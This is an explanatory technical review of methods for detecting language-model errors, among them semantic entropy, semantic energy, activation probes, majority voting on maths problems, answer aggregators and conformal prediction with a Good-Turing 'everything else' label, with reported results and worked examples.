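A model can also repeat a mistake on a question that it answers correctly under a different prompt. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such cases by asking a model each question six times, keeping the questions it got right every time, and then changing the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

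With prompts resembling ordinary use, three models got between 4% and 11% of these known questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues then set the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and counted the errors made with certainty above it. These high-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of all errors, depending on the model, dataset and certainty measure. When semantic entropy was the measure, they made up 23% of instruction-tuned Mistral's errors on trivia questions and 31% on questions that people had typed into Google.

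The same questions tended to produce high-certainty errors under different prompts, which suggests that these were not just errors that an imperfect threshold happened to put on the wrong side. For the Mistral model, two prompts' sets of high-certainty errors overlapped by 25% on the Google questions, compared with 10% for randomly chosen errors.

In these cases, the model can produce the right answer, but the samples don't include it. The sampled answers depend on how the question is worded, so sampling more answers to the same prompt may never produce the right one.

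Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, made rewording the basis of a new classification. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in up to 30 equivalent wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation". (Farquhar and colleagues had used "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, almost the opposite, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.)

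How much a model's wrong answers vary between samples doesn't determine whether rewording the prompt will correct them. A model that invents a different date every time has high semantic entropy, but it may still never give the right date however the prompt is reworded. Another model might wrongly answer "Arctic fox" ten times out of ten under one prompt and correctly answer "polar bear" under another. Its entropy is zero under the first prompt, even though rewording corrects the error.

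With ten rewordings, Kim and colleagues found that 62% of errors were curable and 36% survived, while the model expressed doubt in the remaining 2%. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share of errors that survived without any expression of doubt fell to 4%, and the share with some doubt rose to 32%. Many of the errors that had looked firm were therefore guesses that the earlier instructions had encouraged.

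### Four sources of further information

**Raw scores.** As in image classifiers, softmax discards the overall level of the raw scores, which a language model computes for every possible next token. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use that level to distinguish between unanimous answers. For a group of answers $C$ from $n$ samples, they compute

$$U(C)=-\frac1n\sum_{i\in C}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}z_{i,t},$$

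where $z_{i,t}$ is the raw score of the token chosen at position $t$ of answer $i$, and $T_i$ is the answer's length. A lower value means more confidence. Suppose two questions each get unanimous answers, with raw scores averaging 25 for one and 15 for the other. Both have a semantic entropy of 0, but their energies are −25 and −15, so the method trusts the first answer more.

On two models and two datasets, Semantic Energy raised the overall AUROC from 0.70–0.77 to 0.75–0.81. On questions with unanimous answers, where semantic entropy always scores 0.5, it reached 0.59 to 0.67. That is an improvement, but it still ranks a wrong unanimous answer above a right one at least a third of the time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the method's weakness, which is that the standard training objective doesn't fix the level of the raw scores. Any link between that level and the model's knowledge is a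 side effect of how training starts and of the limits it puts on the model's parameters. Results with raw scores were similarly mixed in image recognition.

Probes trained on a model's activations did better than Semantic Energy on consistent errors, though in different tests. They add two sources of information, the model's internal state and people's judgments about which past answers were right. Relying on those judgments is also their main limitation, because a probe trained on one dataset can work poorly on others. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone and applied it to three other datasets, the average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. On one dataset with an unusual format, the TruthfulQA probes scored below 0.5, but a new probe trained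 on that dataset reached 0.99, so the activations did contain the information, in a direction the TruthfulQA probes did not use.

An overseer therefore needs labeled examples that resemble the cases to come. If the people labeling them share the model's misconception, the probe will learn to classify it as correct. The tests also differ from ordinary use, because Cho and colleagues ran their probes on answers from the datasets, not on text that the models wrote freely.

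Farquhar and colleagues suggested rewording the question as well as varying the random seed, which they compared to cross-examination. This can add new candidate answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the right answer replaced the typical curable error in only 13% to 17% of rewordings. If rewordings were independent, ten of them would include at least one right answer about 75% to 85% of the time. However, the right answer would usually appear only once or twice, so the mistake would still win a vote.

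Kim and colleagues could identify the right answer because they had an answer key. An overseer without one would see only that the answers had changed, which is a reason to check but doesn't show which answer to believe. Inviting the model to admit doubt is easier to use, because an overseer can recognize "I don't know" without an answer key. But the published shares cover only questions the model got wrong, so they don't show how often the same invitation makes the model express doubt about correct answers.

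When a model repeats an error however the question is reworded, the right answer has to come from outside the model. Kim and colleagues found that methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of these errors, while other methods corrected almost none. Even the methods that supply outside knowledge often failed, perhaps because that knowledge did not include the missing fact.

Different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a measure that needs only text. The measure compares how similar a model's answers are to each other and to other models' answers, and it raises the uncertainty score if the model agrees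 with itself but not with the others. In tests with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks that required long answers, adding this comparison flagged confident errors that agreement within one model had missed.

Tan and colleagues instead gave the answer to a second model and ran a probe on that model's activations. Combining this probe with the original one raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88, with probes trained on the other dataset. Larger second models helped most. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked a 7-billion-parameter one from the same family, the best combination gave the smaller model's activations no weight. Much of the gain may therefore come from the larger model's greater knowledge, and someone overseeing the most capable model available has no larger one to use. Models also share some errors, which makes agreement between two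 of them weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

### What a zero is worth

When semantic entropy is low, a model will probably give the same answer if asked the same question in the same way. How strongly low entropy correlates with correctness depends on the model and the questions. Unanimous answers have an entropy of zero, but many are wrong. In the results for Semantic Energy, 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers to a set of Chinese factual questions were wrong, as were 25% on TriviaQA. For a larger model, ERNIE-21B-A3B, the figures were 23% and 14%.

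No measure of agreement can settle a single case, as an example from Mason and Anand's *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) helps show. Someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. A given model has the same probabilities over answers whether the study exists or the name is invented, so its samples have the same semantic entropy. Mason and Anand propose that AI providers also export the entropy of each token, which reached an AUROC of 0.757 in their tests. That helps on average, but a given model's token probabilities are also the same in both situations, and in the same tests models were more confident in made-up citations than in real ones. Determining whether the study exists requires a source whose contents depend on its existence, such as a library catalogue.

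The measure is still useful for deciding what to check first. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong, of which 100 are consistent errors, and 600 of its 700 right answers are unanimous. Checking every answer that isn't unanimous catches 200 errors, and the error rate among the unchecked answers is 14%, compared with 30% overall. Now suppose a better model makes half as many varying errors but just as many consistent ones, in line with the trend that Tan and colleagues found. It gets 200 questions wrong. If the same proportion of its right answers is unanimous, 13% of the unchecked answers are wrong, and the check catches half of all errors instead of two-thirds.

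An overseer can measure this remaining error rate by checking a random sample of the unanimous answers against reliable sources. If 14 out of 100 are wrong, the true rate for that kind of question is probably between about 7% and 21%. The overseer has to repeat the estimate when the model, prompt or type of question changes, and can only make it for answers that someone can check.

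## Majority voting in mathematics: right answers missing from the sample

A competition mathematics problem usually has one short answer, such as 510, which a language model can reach by many routes. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples many worked solutions to the same problem, ignores the working and returns the most frequent final answer. Correct solutions should all reach the same answer, while mistaken ones should reach many different answers. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers in such a sample disagree. The winning answer's share of the votes is not necessarily the probability that it is right, though it is easy to read it that way.

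A majority vote can be wrong because the right answer was sampled but outvoted, or because it was never sampled. A better way of choosing among the sampled answers could fix only the first kind of error.

### Outvoted or never sampled

If each independent sample has probability $p$ of being right, the chance that $n$ samples contain no right answer is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each sample has probability $p=0.05$ of being right, there is a 44% chance that 16 samples will all miss the right answer. At $p=0.01$ that chance is 85%, and it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the right answer at least once.

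The formula applies to a single problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that it overstates availability when $p$ is an average over a mixed set of problems. Suppose $p$ is 0.1 on half the problems and zero on the rest. The average is 0.05, so the formula predicts that 16 samples will include a right answer 56% of the time. The true figure is 41%, because no number of samples helps on the problems where $p$ is zero.

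When the right answer is among the candidates, whether it wins the vote depends on how much the wrong answers agree with each other. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a pool of 20 answers, eight of them right, from which nine are drawn at random to vote. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers all differ, but 20.5% of the time if they are all the same.

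With more samples, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples per problem from a small Llama model on 500 mathematics problems. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. The right answer appeared among the samples for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45%, and its accuracy barely improved after the first 64 samples. The right answer received more than half the votes on only 20% of the problems, so most of the correct votes depended on the errors being split among different wrong answers.

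In that experiment, the right answer appeared in the sample in about 78% of the cases where the majority vote was wrong. The results differ for stronger models with fewer samples.

### Competition problems with 16 samples

Ma and Zhang tested three open reasoning models, R1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, on 30 questions from each of five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. The models' names include their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. The right answer was in the sample in 87.7% of cases, and the majority vote chose it in 78.4%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was in the sample only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

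| Outcome | Per 1,000 votes |
|---|---|
| Vote right | 784 |
| Vote wrong, right answer in the sample | 93 |
| Vote wrong, right answer missing | 123 |

A perfect judge choosing among the samples would therefore still be wrong 123 times in 1,000. Real judges recovered far fewer than the 93 available. In earlier tests under a different protocol, a model that checked its own leading answers gained 0.1 percentage points in accuracy. When a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, chose among R1-8B's five leading answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 points on the development questions.

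The experiment doesn't show how many of the missing answers a larger sample would have found. (An estimate of the missing mass would not settle this, because it doesn't show whether any of the unseen probability belongs to the right answer.)

### Overruling the vote

A method that produces new answers can find a right answer missing from the original sample, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ma and Zhang collected eight more answers to each question and overruled the vote only when enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. These answers came from the same model solving the problem again, from running Python programs that the model wrote, or from a second model.

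The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, by how many of the eight had to agree. The figures for second models are averages over pairs of models.

| Source of the eight answers | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate second model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
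| Less accurate second model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Each net change is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced. Requiring five programs to agree corrected 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67. Requiring six corrected slightly fewer, 2.59, and introduced none. With a more accurate second model, a threshold of five corrected 9.04 errors per 100 cases and introduced about 0.4. A less accurate model introduced more errors than it corrected at thresholds of five and six, although its effect on accuracy was statistically uncertain at every threshold.

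More reasoning by the same model changed few answers. When the original vote was wrong, the eight new solutions produced no answer with five votes in 60% of cases and repeated the wrong answer in 31%. They overturned the wrong answer in less than 5%.

The new solutions are more useful for flagging votes that may be wrong. Ma and Zhang's breakdown implies that a vote repeated by at least five of the eight new solutions was wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 22% for all votes. When all eight repeated it, it was wrong about 4% of the time, but only 48% of votes had that level of agreement. Agreement was strong evidence on these problems, though the remaining errors were ones the models make consistently.

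Programs helped partly because running them produced information the model could not supply by reasoning. In a separate test, running gpt-oss-20b's programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict what the same programs would print changed no answers. But the corrections involved only five questions, and a program that runs without errors may still solve the wrong problem if the model misread the question.

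Adding a second model improved accuracy mostly because the second model was more accurate. R1-8B's vote was right 69.6% of the time alone and 83.6% when Qwen3-30B was added at the five-answer threshold. A vote among the same eight Qwen3-30B answers alone was right 84.0% of the time. No pair of models was clearly more accurate than the better model in the pair.

All the wrong votes came from just 57 distinct questions. When all eight programs had to agree, they changed the answer on only eight questions. Ma and Zhang also saw results before deciding to weight the contests equally, although the gains from programs were similar on the full set of 183 eligible questions.

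### Multiple-choice questions on which voting hurts

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. With 64 samples per question, voting was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

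Both results are possible because voting moves accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. If 30% of samples give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong answer, a vote over 64 samples lowers accuracy from 30% to almost zero. If those shares are reversed, voting raises accuracy from 60% to nearly 100%. The gain of about 40 points is larger than the loss of about 30, so average accuracy can rise even when somewhat more questions lose accuracy than gain it.

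The headline percentages also count tiny losses, such as a fall from 2% to zero. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) uses a different baseline, the answer a model gives when it always picks its most probable next token. Against that baseline, voting turned a right answer into a wrong one on 3.8% of questions for Gemma and 7.5% to 7.8% for Qwen models.

Bahuguna's results on agreement are more worrying for anyone who treats the vote share as confidence.

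| Winner's share of the votes | Winner right, Qwen2.5-7B | Winner right, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Even when at least three-quarters of Llama's samples agreed, the most common answer was barely more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Bahuguna tried accepting the most common answer among eight samples if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise voting over all 64 samples. This used fewer samples and left accuracy almost unchanged.

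The probability of the answer letter did not help to choose between samples either. When one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the vote, the letter it gave was still typically hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next-best option. Across the whole benchmark, this ratio was somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but Bahuguna found no detectable difference between right and wrong answers to the same question.

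GPQA questions list four options, including the right one, unlike Ma and Zhang's open-ended problems. Qwen chose the right letter at least once on 188 or more of the 198 questions, but random guessing would almost certainly do the same in 64 tries. Bahuguna's experiment therefore deals almost entirely with right answers that were outvoted and gives no evidence about right answers missing from the sample.

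The study covers one benchmark and two small models without extended reasoning, one of which performed near chance. Bahuguna tried to test three reasoning models but could not get usable results through paid online services on a small budget. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly finds that voting is neutral or harmful on hard questions and that high agreement is informative but far from reliable.

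Some evidence from stronger models supports the same conclusion. Bahuguna cites a 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. In 60% of the errors, the model's answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across rewordings of the question.

### Probability on the right answer

A model can give a wrong answer even when it assigned a substantial probability to the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on short factual questions and added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted name for the right answer. This total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers. The share rose with model size in both the Qwen and Llama families.

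In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of about 0.5, but the most probable token was "Mos", with 0.31, so the model began a wrong answer. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning could fix such a case, because votes for the cathedral's different names would be counted together.

If the right answer really has a probability of 0.2, 16 samples will miss it less than 3% of the time. Yeom and colleagues' measure only loosely tracks that probability, though, because different answers can share a first token. In about 80% of the cases they counted, the model's first token fitted the right answer but the rest did not, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The probability of "Adam" includes both names. In only 3% to 10% of all wrong outputs, the right answer was well supported at the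 first token but the model produced a different token there.

### Aggregators that write a new answer

An aggregator reads the candidate solutions and writes its own instead of counting votes. It can copy a candidate, combine correct steps from several flawed ones, or solve the problem again, so it can in principle be right when every candidate is wrong.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to read eight candidate solutions and give a final answer, rewarding it only when that answer was right. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, its accuracy was 50.0%, compared with 45.9% for majority voting and 44.9% for the same model without the training. The right answer was among the eight candidates 61.4% of the time, so the model could have reached 50.0% without ever supplying a right answer that was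 missing from them.

Zhao and colleagues give one example in which the aggregator found a correct answer that no candidate had given. The candidates' answers to a geometry problem included 15, 28 and 508. The aggregator calculated the correct answer, 510, although its reasoning wavered between 510 and 508.

Systematic measurements show that models rarely reach the right answer when all the candidates they are given are wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Refine*, trained a 7-billion-parameter aggregator to produce a final answer from four candidates, and sorted its results by how many candidates were right. With one right candidate, it succeeded 60.2% of the time on the 2024 AIME, against 18.8% for voting. With none, where voting always fails, it succeeded 5.9% of the time on the AIME and between 3.4% and 9.0% across five benchmarks. But its instructions were to solve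 the problem itself if all the candidates were wrong, and the experiment did not measure how often it would have succeeded without reading them.

In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, Farmanfarmaian (2026) gave the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B each problem both with four candidate solutions and on its own.

| Right candidates out of four | Reads the candidates | Solves afresh | Majority vote |
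|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When every candidate was wrong, reading them nearly halved the model's chance of success. Farmanfarmaian built each set of four from a larger pool of solutions to include a chosen number of right answers, so the table doesn't show how often all four would be wrong in ordinary use. When two or more candidates were right, reading them helped. Simple voting scored higher still, but not by a statistically clear margin. When exactly one was right, the benefit of reading the candidates over solving the problem afresh was also uncertain.

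Copying may explain part of the harm. When the aggregator and all the candidates were wrong, the aggregator's answer matched a candidate's 85% of the time on one contest and 89% on the other. Wrong answers from fresh solves matched a candidate's by coincidence 37% and 51% of the time. But replacing the candidates with solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points compared with a fresh solve. The aggregator also wrote only about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 for a fresh solve, so it may have done less work. Farmanfarmaian leaves the cause open.

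In an artificial test, the aggregator could combine partial results. Each answer was the sum of two numbers, and two wrong candidates each contained one of them. It found the sum 76.7% of the time when given the candidates' working, and never without it. It is unknown how often real solutions contain such complementary pieces. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained another small aggregator that beat majority voting. It sometimes appeared to find the right answer when no candidate had it, but according to Farmanfarmaian, the researchers attribute most of these cases to errors in extracting the candidates' answers.

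Farmanfarmaian's experiment used one small, untrained aggregator, 60 contest problems, and candidates cut off at their first answer. The result for all-wrong sets depended on about 20 problems. Larger or trained aggregators may do better, and methods that repeat the aggregation may too. Farmanfarmaian cites one such method, recursive self-aggregation, which scored 73.2% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 68.3% for voting with the same number of generated solutions.

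Open-ended questions leave more room for improvement because a candidate can be partly right. *KARL* (2026) describes an aggregator that wrote a better answer than any of its five candidates 23.7% of the time on one such benchmark, though the better answers were not necessarily correct.

An overseer without an answer key can't tell how many candidates are right, and so can't tell whether reading them will help or harm. A newly written answer also has no vote share. Running the aggregator several times would produce one, but every run would read the same candidates, so the runs might agree only because they all copied the same mistake.

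## Prediction sets with an "everything else" label

A prediction set is a list of answers meant to include the right one at a rate the user chooses, such as 95% of the time. Conformal prediction, a technique from the late 1990s, can build such sets from almost any model's scores. But when the candidates are sampled answers, the right one may not be among them, in which case no set drawn only from the samples can include it. A method from 2025 addresses this by adding a catch-all label to the list.

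### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a photo app gives each bird species a probability, and a user wants sets that contain the true species 90% of the time. The user needs some calibration cases, which are photos whose species people have already confirmed. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score each calibration photo as one minus the probability that the app gave to the true species. A high score means that the app did badly.
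2. Sort the scores. With $n$ photos and a target of $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the score at rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. With 99 photos and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest.
3. For a new photo, return every species whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every species with a probability of at least 15%. A photo that the app rates as heron 70%, egret 20% and stork 10% gets the set "heron, egret".

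This works because, if the new photo comes from the same source as the 99 calibration photos, the score of its true species is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Statisticians call this same-source condition exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The app's probabilities don't have to be accurate, though a worse app produces longer sets.

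The true species has to be on the app's list, because otherwise it has no score. If the list is complete, the prediction set can always grow until it includes every species.

### Why sampled answers hit a ceiling

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so most conformal methods for open-ended questions build their prediction sets from sampled answers. Such a set can contain the correct answer only if that answer was sampled, so coverage can't exceed availability, the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples. Availability was 87.7% on Ma and Zhang's contest problems, so no rule for choosing among the samples could have reached 95% coverage.

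Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls this limit the matchability ceiling. If the right answer is among the samples for only 40% of questions, a coverage target of 90% is unattainable. Calibration gives the worst possible score to every calibration question whose right answer is missing from the samples. If there are too many of these questions, the threshold rises until the sets contain every sampled answer, and coverage is still below the target. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) likewise states that the target has to be below the share of calibration questions for which the right answer was sampled.

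One option is a weaker guarantee. Azizi proves that if one calibrates only on questions whose right answer was sampled, the prediction sets reach the target coverage on new questions of that kind. The guarantee doesn't apply to questions whose right answer wasn't sampled, and a user can't tell which questions those are.

### Adding the label

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) keep the original coverage guarantee by adding an "everything else" label, which stands for every answer the model has not yet given. A set that contains this label always counts as covering the truth, but it is nearly useless because the answer could still be anything. The method therefore tries to reach the target coverage while using the label as rarely as possible.

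It relies on the missing mass, the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared. If answer $j$ has probability $p_j$, it is absent from $t$ independent samples with probability $(1-p_j)^t$, so the expected missing mass is

$$\theta(t)=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^t.$$

The $p_j$ are unknown, but the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, requires only a count. If $N_1$ is the number of different answers that appeared exactly once, the estimate is $N_1/t$. If we remove one sample, its answer is new to the rest only if it appeared exactly once, so $N_1/t$ is the share of samples whose answers would have been new.

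The method also has to decide when to stop sampling. One more sample changes the expected missing mass by

$$\theta(t+1)-\theta(t)=-\sum_j p_j^2(1-p_j)^t.$$

The sum on the right is closely related to the expected number of answers that appear exactly twice in $t+2$ samples, which is $\frac{(t+2)(t+1)}{2}\sum_j p_j^2(1-p_j)^t$. Rearranging this and approximating $(t+2)(t+1)$ by $t^2$ gives the estimate $-2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. Sampling stops when this estimate is close to zero, because another sample would then reveal little. The inequality printed in the paper points the other way, but the text makes the intention clear. The method uses a separate group of calibration questions to choose the cut-off, so that the average number of samples stays within a budget.

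The signal is also zero when no answer has appeared exactly twice, which is always true after one sample. A practical version therefore needs a minimum number of samples, which the printed algorithm doesn't include.

### A worked example

Suppose ten samples give answer A six times, B twice, and C and D once each. Two answers (C and D) appeared once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 0.2. One answer (B) appeared twice, so the signal is −2 × 1/10², or −0.02. An eleventh sample should therefore lower the missing mass from about 0.20 to about 0.18.

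The method then estimates a probability for each candidate. In their experiments, Noorani and colleagues scaled the observed shares so that they and the missing mass add up to 1. Here the four answers share the remaining 0.8. (The paper also gives a Good-Turing formula for answers already seen, but it would assign A a probability of zero, because no answer appeared seven times.)

A sampled answer's score is one minus its probability. The score of "everything else" is two minus the missing mass.

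| Candidate | Times sampled | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| B | 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| C | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| D | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

Sampled answers score between 0 and 1, and the extra 1 puts the score of "everything else" between 1 and 2. The label therefore enters a set only when the threshold is high enough to include every sampled answer. Noorani and colleagues prove that placing the label last is optimal if avoiding it matters much more than keeping sets short. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities over answers match the true ones.

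Calibration sets the threshold as before. If the model sampled the right answer to a calibration question, the question gets that answer's score. Otherwise it gets the score of "everything else".

If there are 99 calibration questions and the right answer is among the samples for 91 of them, the threshold for a 90% target is the 90th smallest score. That score belongs to a sampled answer and is below 1, so "everything else" never appears in a set. For a 95% target, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, which belongs to one of the eight questions with a missing answer. If the estimated missing mass for that question was 0.3, the threshold is 1.7, and "everything else" is included whenever the missing mass is at least 0.3. The set in the table would leave it out. At 97%, the threshold might rise to 1.9, and the set would then include it.

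### Results on three datasets

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of question, after removing any multiple-choice options. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct answered 300 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Llama-3 8B-Instruct answered 250 questions about identifying shapes from drawing commands and 250 about dates, both from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

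Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones. Conformal Language Modeling (CLM) keeps sampling until it meets a calibrated stopping rule, and SCOPE-Gen filters the samples in stages. Neither has an "everything else" label, so, as the researchers explain, both are valid only for targets that the samples can reach. The researchers added the label to both methods and gave the new method the same average number of samples.

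| Dataset | Target | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

The last three columns show the share of sets that contained "everything else". The new method's actual coverage was within about one percentage point of the target on all three datasets.

The GSM8K result comes from the target at which the new method's lead over SCOPE-Gen was largest. In a second comparison on the same dataset, the new method used the label in 48% of sets at a target of 97%, against 56% for SCOPE-Gen. At 90%, the new method never used it and SCOPE-Gen used it in 10% of sets. At 80%, neither method used it. The 16% figure had a standard deviation of 14 points across splits. One reason may be that at most 150 questions were available for calibration, so a 95% threshold depended on the seven or so with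 the worst scores.

Both parts of the method helped. Choosing the number of samples separately for each question helped most when the sampling budget was small. With a large budget, the samples already included most of the right answers the model could give, so the gain shrank.

### What the 95% covers

Coverage counts a set as a success if it contains either the right answer or "everything else". On the shapes dataset with a target of 90%, the new method reached 90% coverage, but 76% of its sets contained "everything else" and so succeeded automatically. The published averages imply that the other 24%, which listed only specific answers, contained the right one only about 58% of the time. On GSM8K with a target of 95%, the same calculation gives 94% for the sets without "everything else".

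An overseer is most likely to act on the sets that name specific answers, but the guarantee doesn't apply to those sets separately. It holds on average over all questions similar to those used for calibration. A system could cover 100% of 900 easy questions and 50% of 100 hard ones and have 95% coverage overall. If the share of hard questions then rose to half, coverage would fall to 75% without any change in the sets.

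### Answers the model will never give

Good-Turing estimates the probability of answers the model has yet to give, not the probability that the true answer is among them. The two are equal if the model's probabilities match the truth, as the optimality proofs assume, but not when the model has a firm misconception.

Suppose all ten samples give the same wrong answer. No answer appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is 0. No answer appears exactly twice, so the stopping signal is also 0 and the method stops sampling. The wrong answer gets a score of 0, the best possible, and "everything else" gets 2, the worst possible. "Everything else" is therefore the last label to enter any prediction set, even though it is the correct one.

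The coverage guarantee still holds when the model gives unanimous wrong answers, because the calibration questions include the same kind of mistake. If 4% of questions get unanimous wrong answers and the target is 95%, all of these errors can fit within the 5% that the guarantee allows. The threshold can then stay below 2, and each of those questions gets a set with one wrong answer and no warning. If 8% of questions are like this, more than 5% of the calibration scores equal 2. The threshold rises to 2, and "everything else" goes into every set, including those for easy questions that the model answers correctly. These sets meet the coverage target, but they don't help an overseer choose what to check.

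The estimate can also be high when the model is right. In the worked example, A may be the correct answer, and the missing mass of 0.2 may consist entirely of rare mistakes.

### Better estimates from few samples

Good-Turing is also imprecise with ten samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general bound on its error for $N$ samples, which holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

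$$|\text{missing mass}-\text{estimate}|\le\frac1N+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}.$$

At 95% confidence, the right-hand side exceeds 1 with fewer than 28 samples, so the bound is uninformative. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take about 2,600 samples. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but three papers from 2026 still found room for improvement.

*SENECA*, by McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, looks for an estimate that is consistent with itself. It guesses a missing mass $m$, shrinks the observed shares to make room for it, and divides $m$ equally among an estimated number of unseen answers, $\nu$. It then calculates how much mass $n$ samples from that distribution would be expected to miss. The right guess is the one that reproduces itself:

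$$m=\sum_u q_u(1-q_u)^n+m\left(1-\frac m\nu\right)^n,\qquad q_u=(1-m)\,\hat p_u,$$

where $\hat p_u$ is the observed share of answer $u$. For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1, the solution is about 0.17 if there are two unseen answers and 0.25 if there are five, compared with Good-Turing's 0.20. The result therefore depends on a second estimate, the number of unseen answers, which is hard to make from a small sample.

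In simulations with ten samples and more than ten possible answers, SENECA's typical error was about 0.16, compared with 0.21 for Good-Turing. With ten or fewer possible answers, the two were almost equal. The improvement mattered less for finding wrong answers from language models. McCabe and Huang tested five models on six datasets, and SENECA's combined AUROC was higher than semantic entropy's but within 0.001 of those of four older entropy estimators. A variant designed for language models came third of all the methods tested.

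*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents SHADE, a method for estimating how many different meanings a model's answers could have. SHADE combines a version of Good-Turing that also uses $N_2$ with a graph of how strongly each answer implies the others. The graph accounts for answers that are close in meaning but not equivalent, while a simple count ignores that closeness. To test SHADE, the researchers drew 100 answers per question, counted the meanings, and tried to predict that number from a few of the answers. With five answers, SHADE was off by 2.86 meanings on average, compared with 3.66 for Good-Turing. With ten, the errors were 3.01 and 3.30.

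SHADE detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.694 when given five samples, compared with 0.671 for ordinary entropy over meanings. With ten samples, ordinary entropy did better, scoring 0.705 to SHADE's 0.694. Pan and colleagues conclude that estimating the number of meanings more accurately doesn't always make wrong answers easier to detect.

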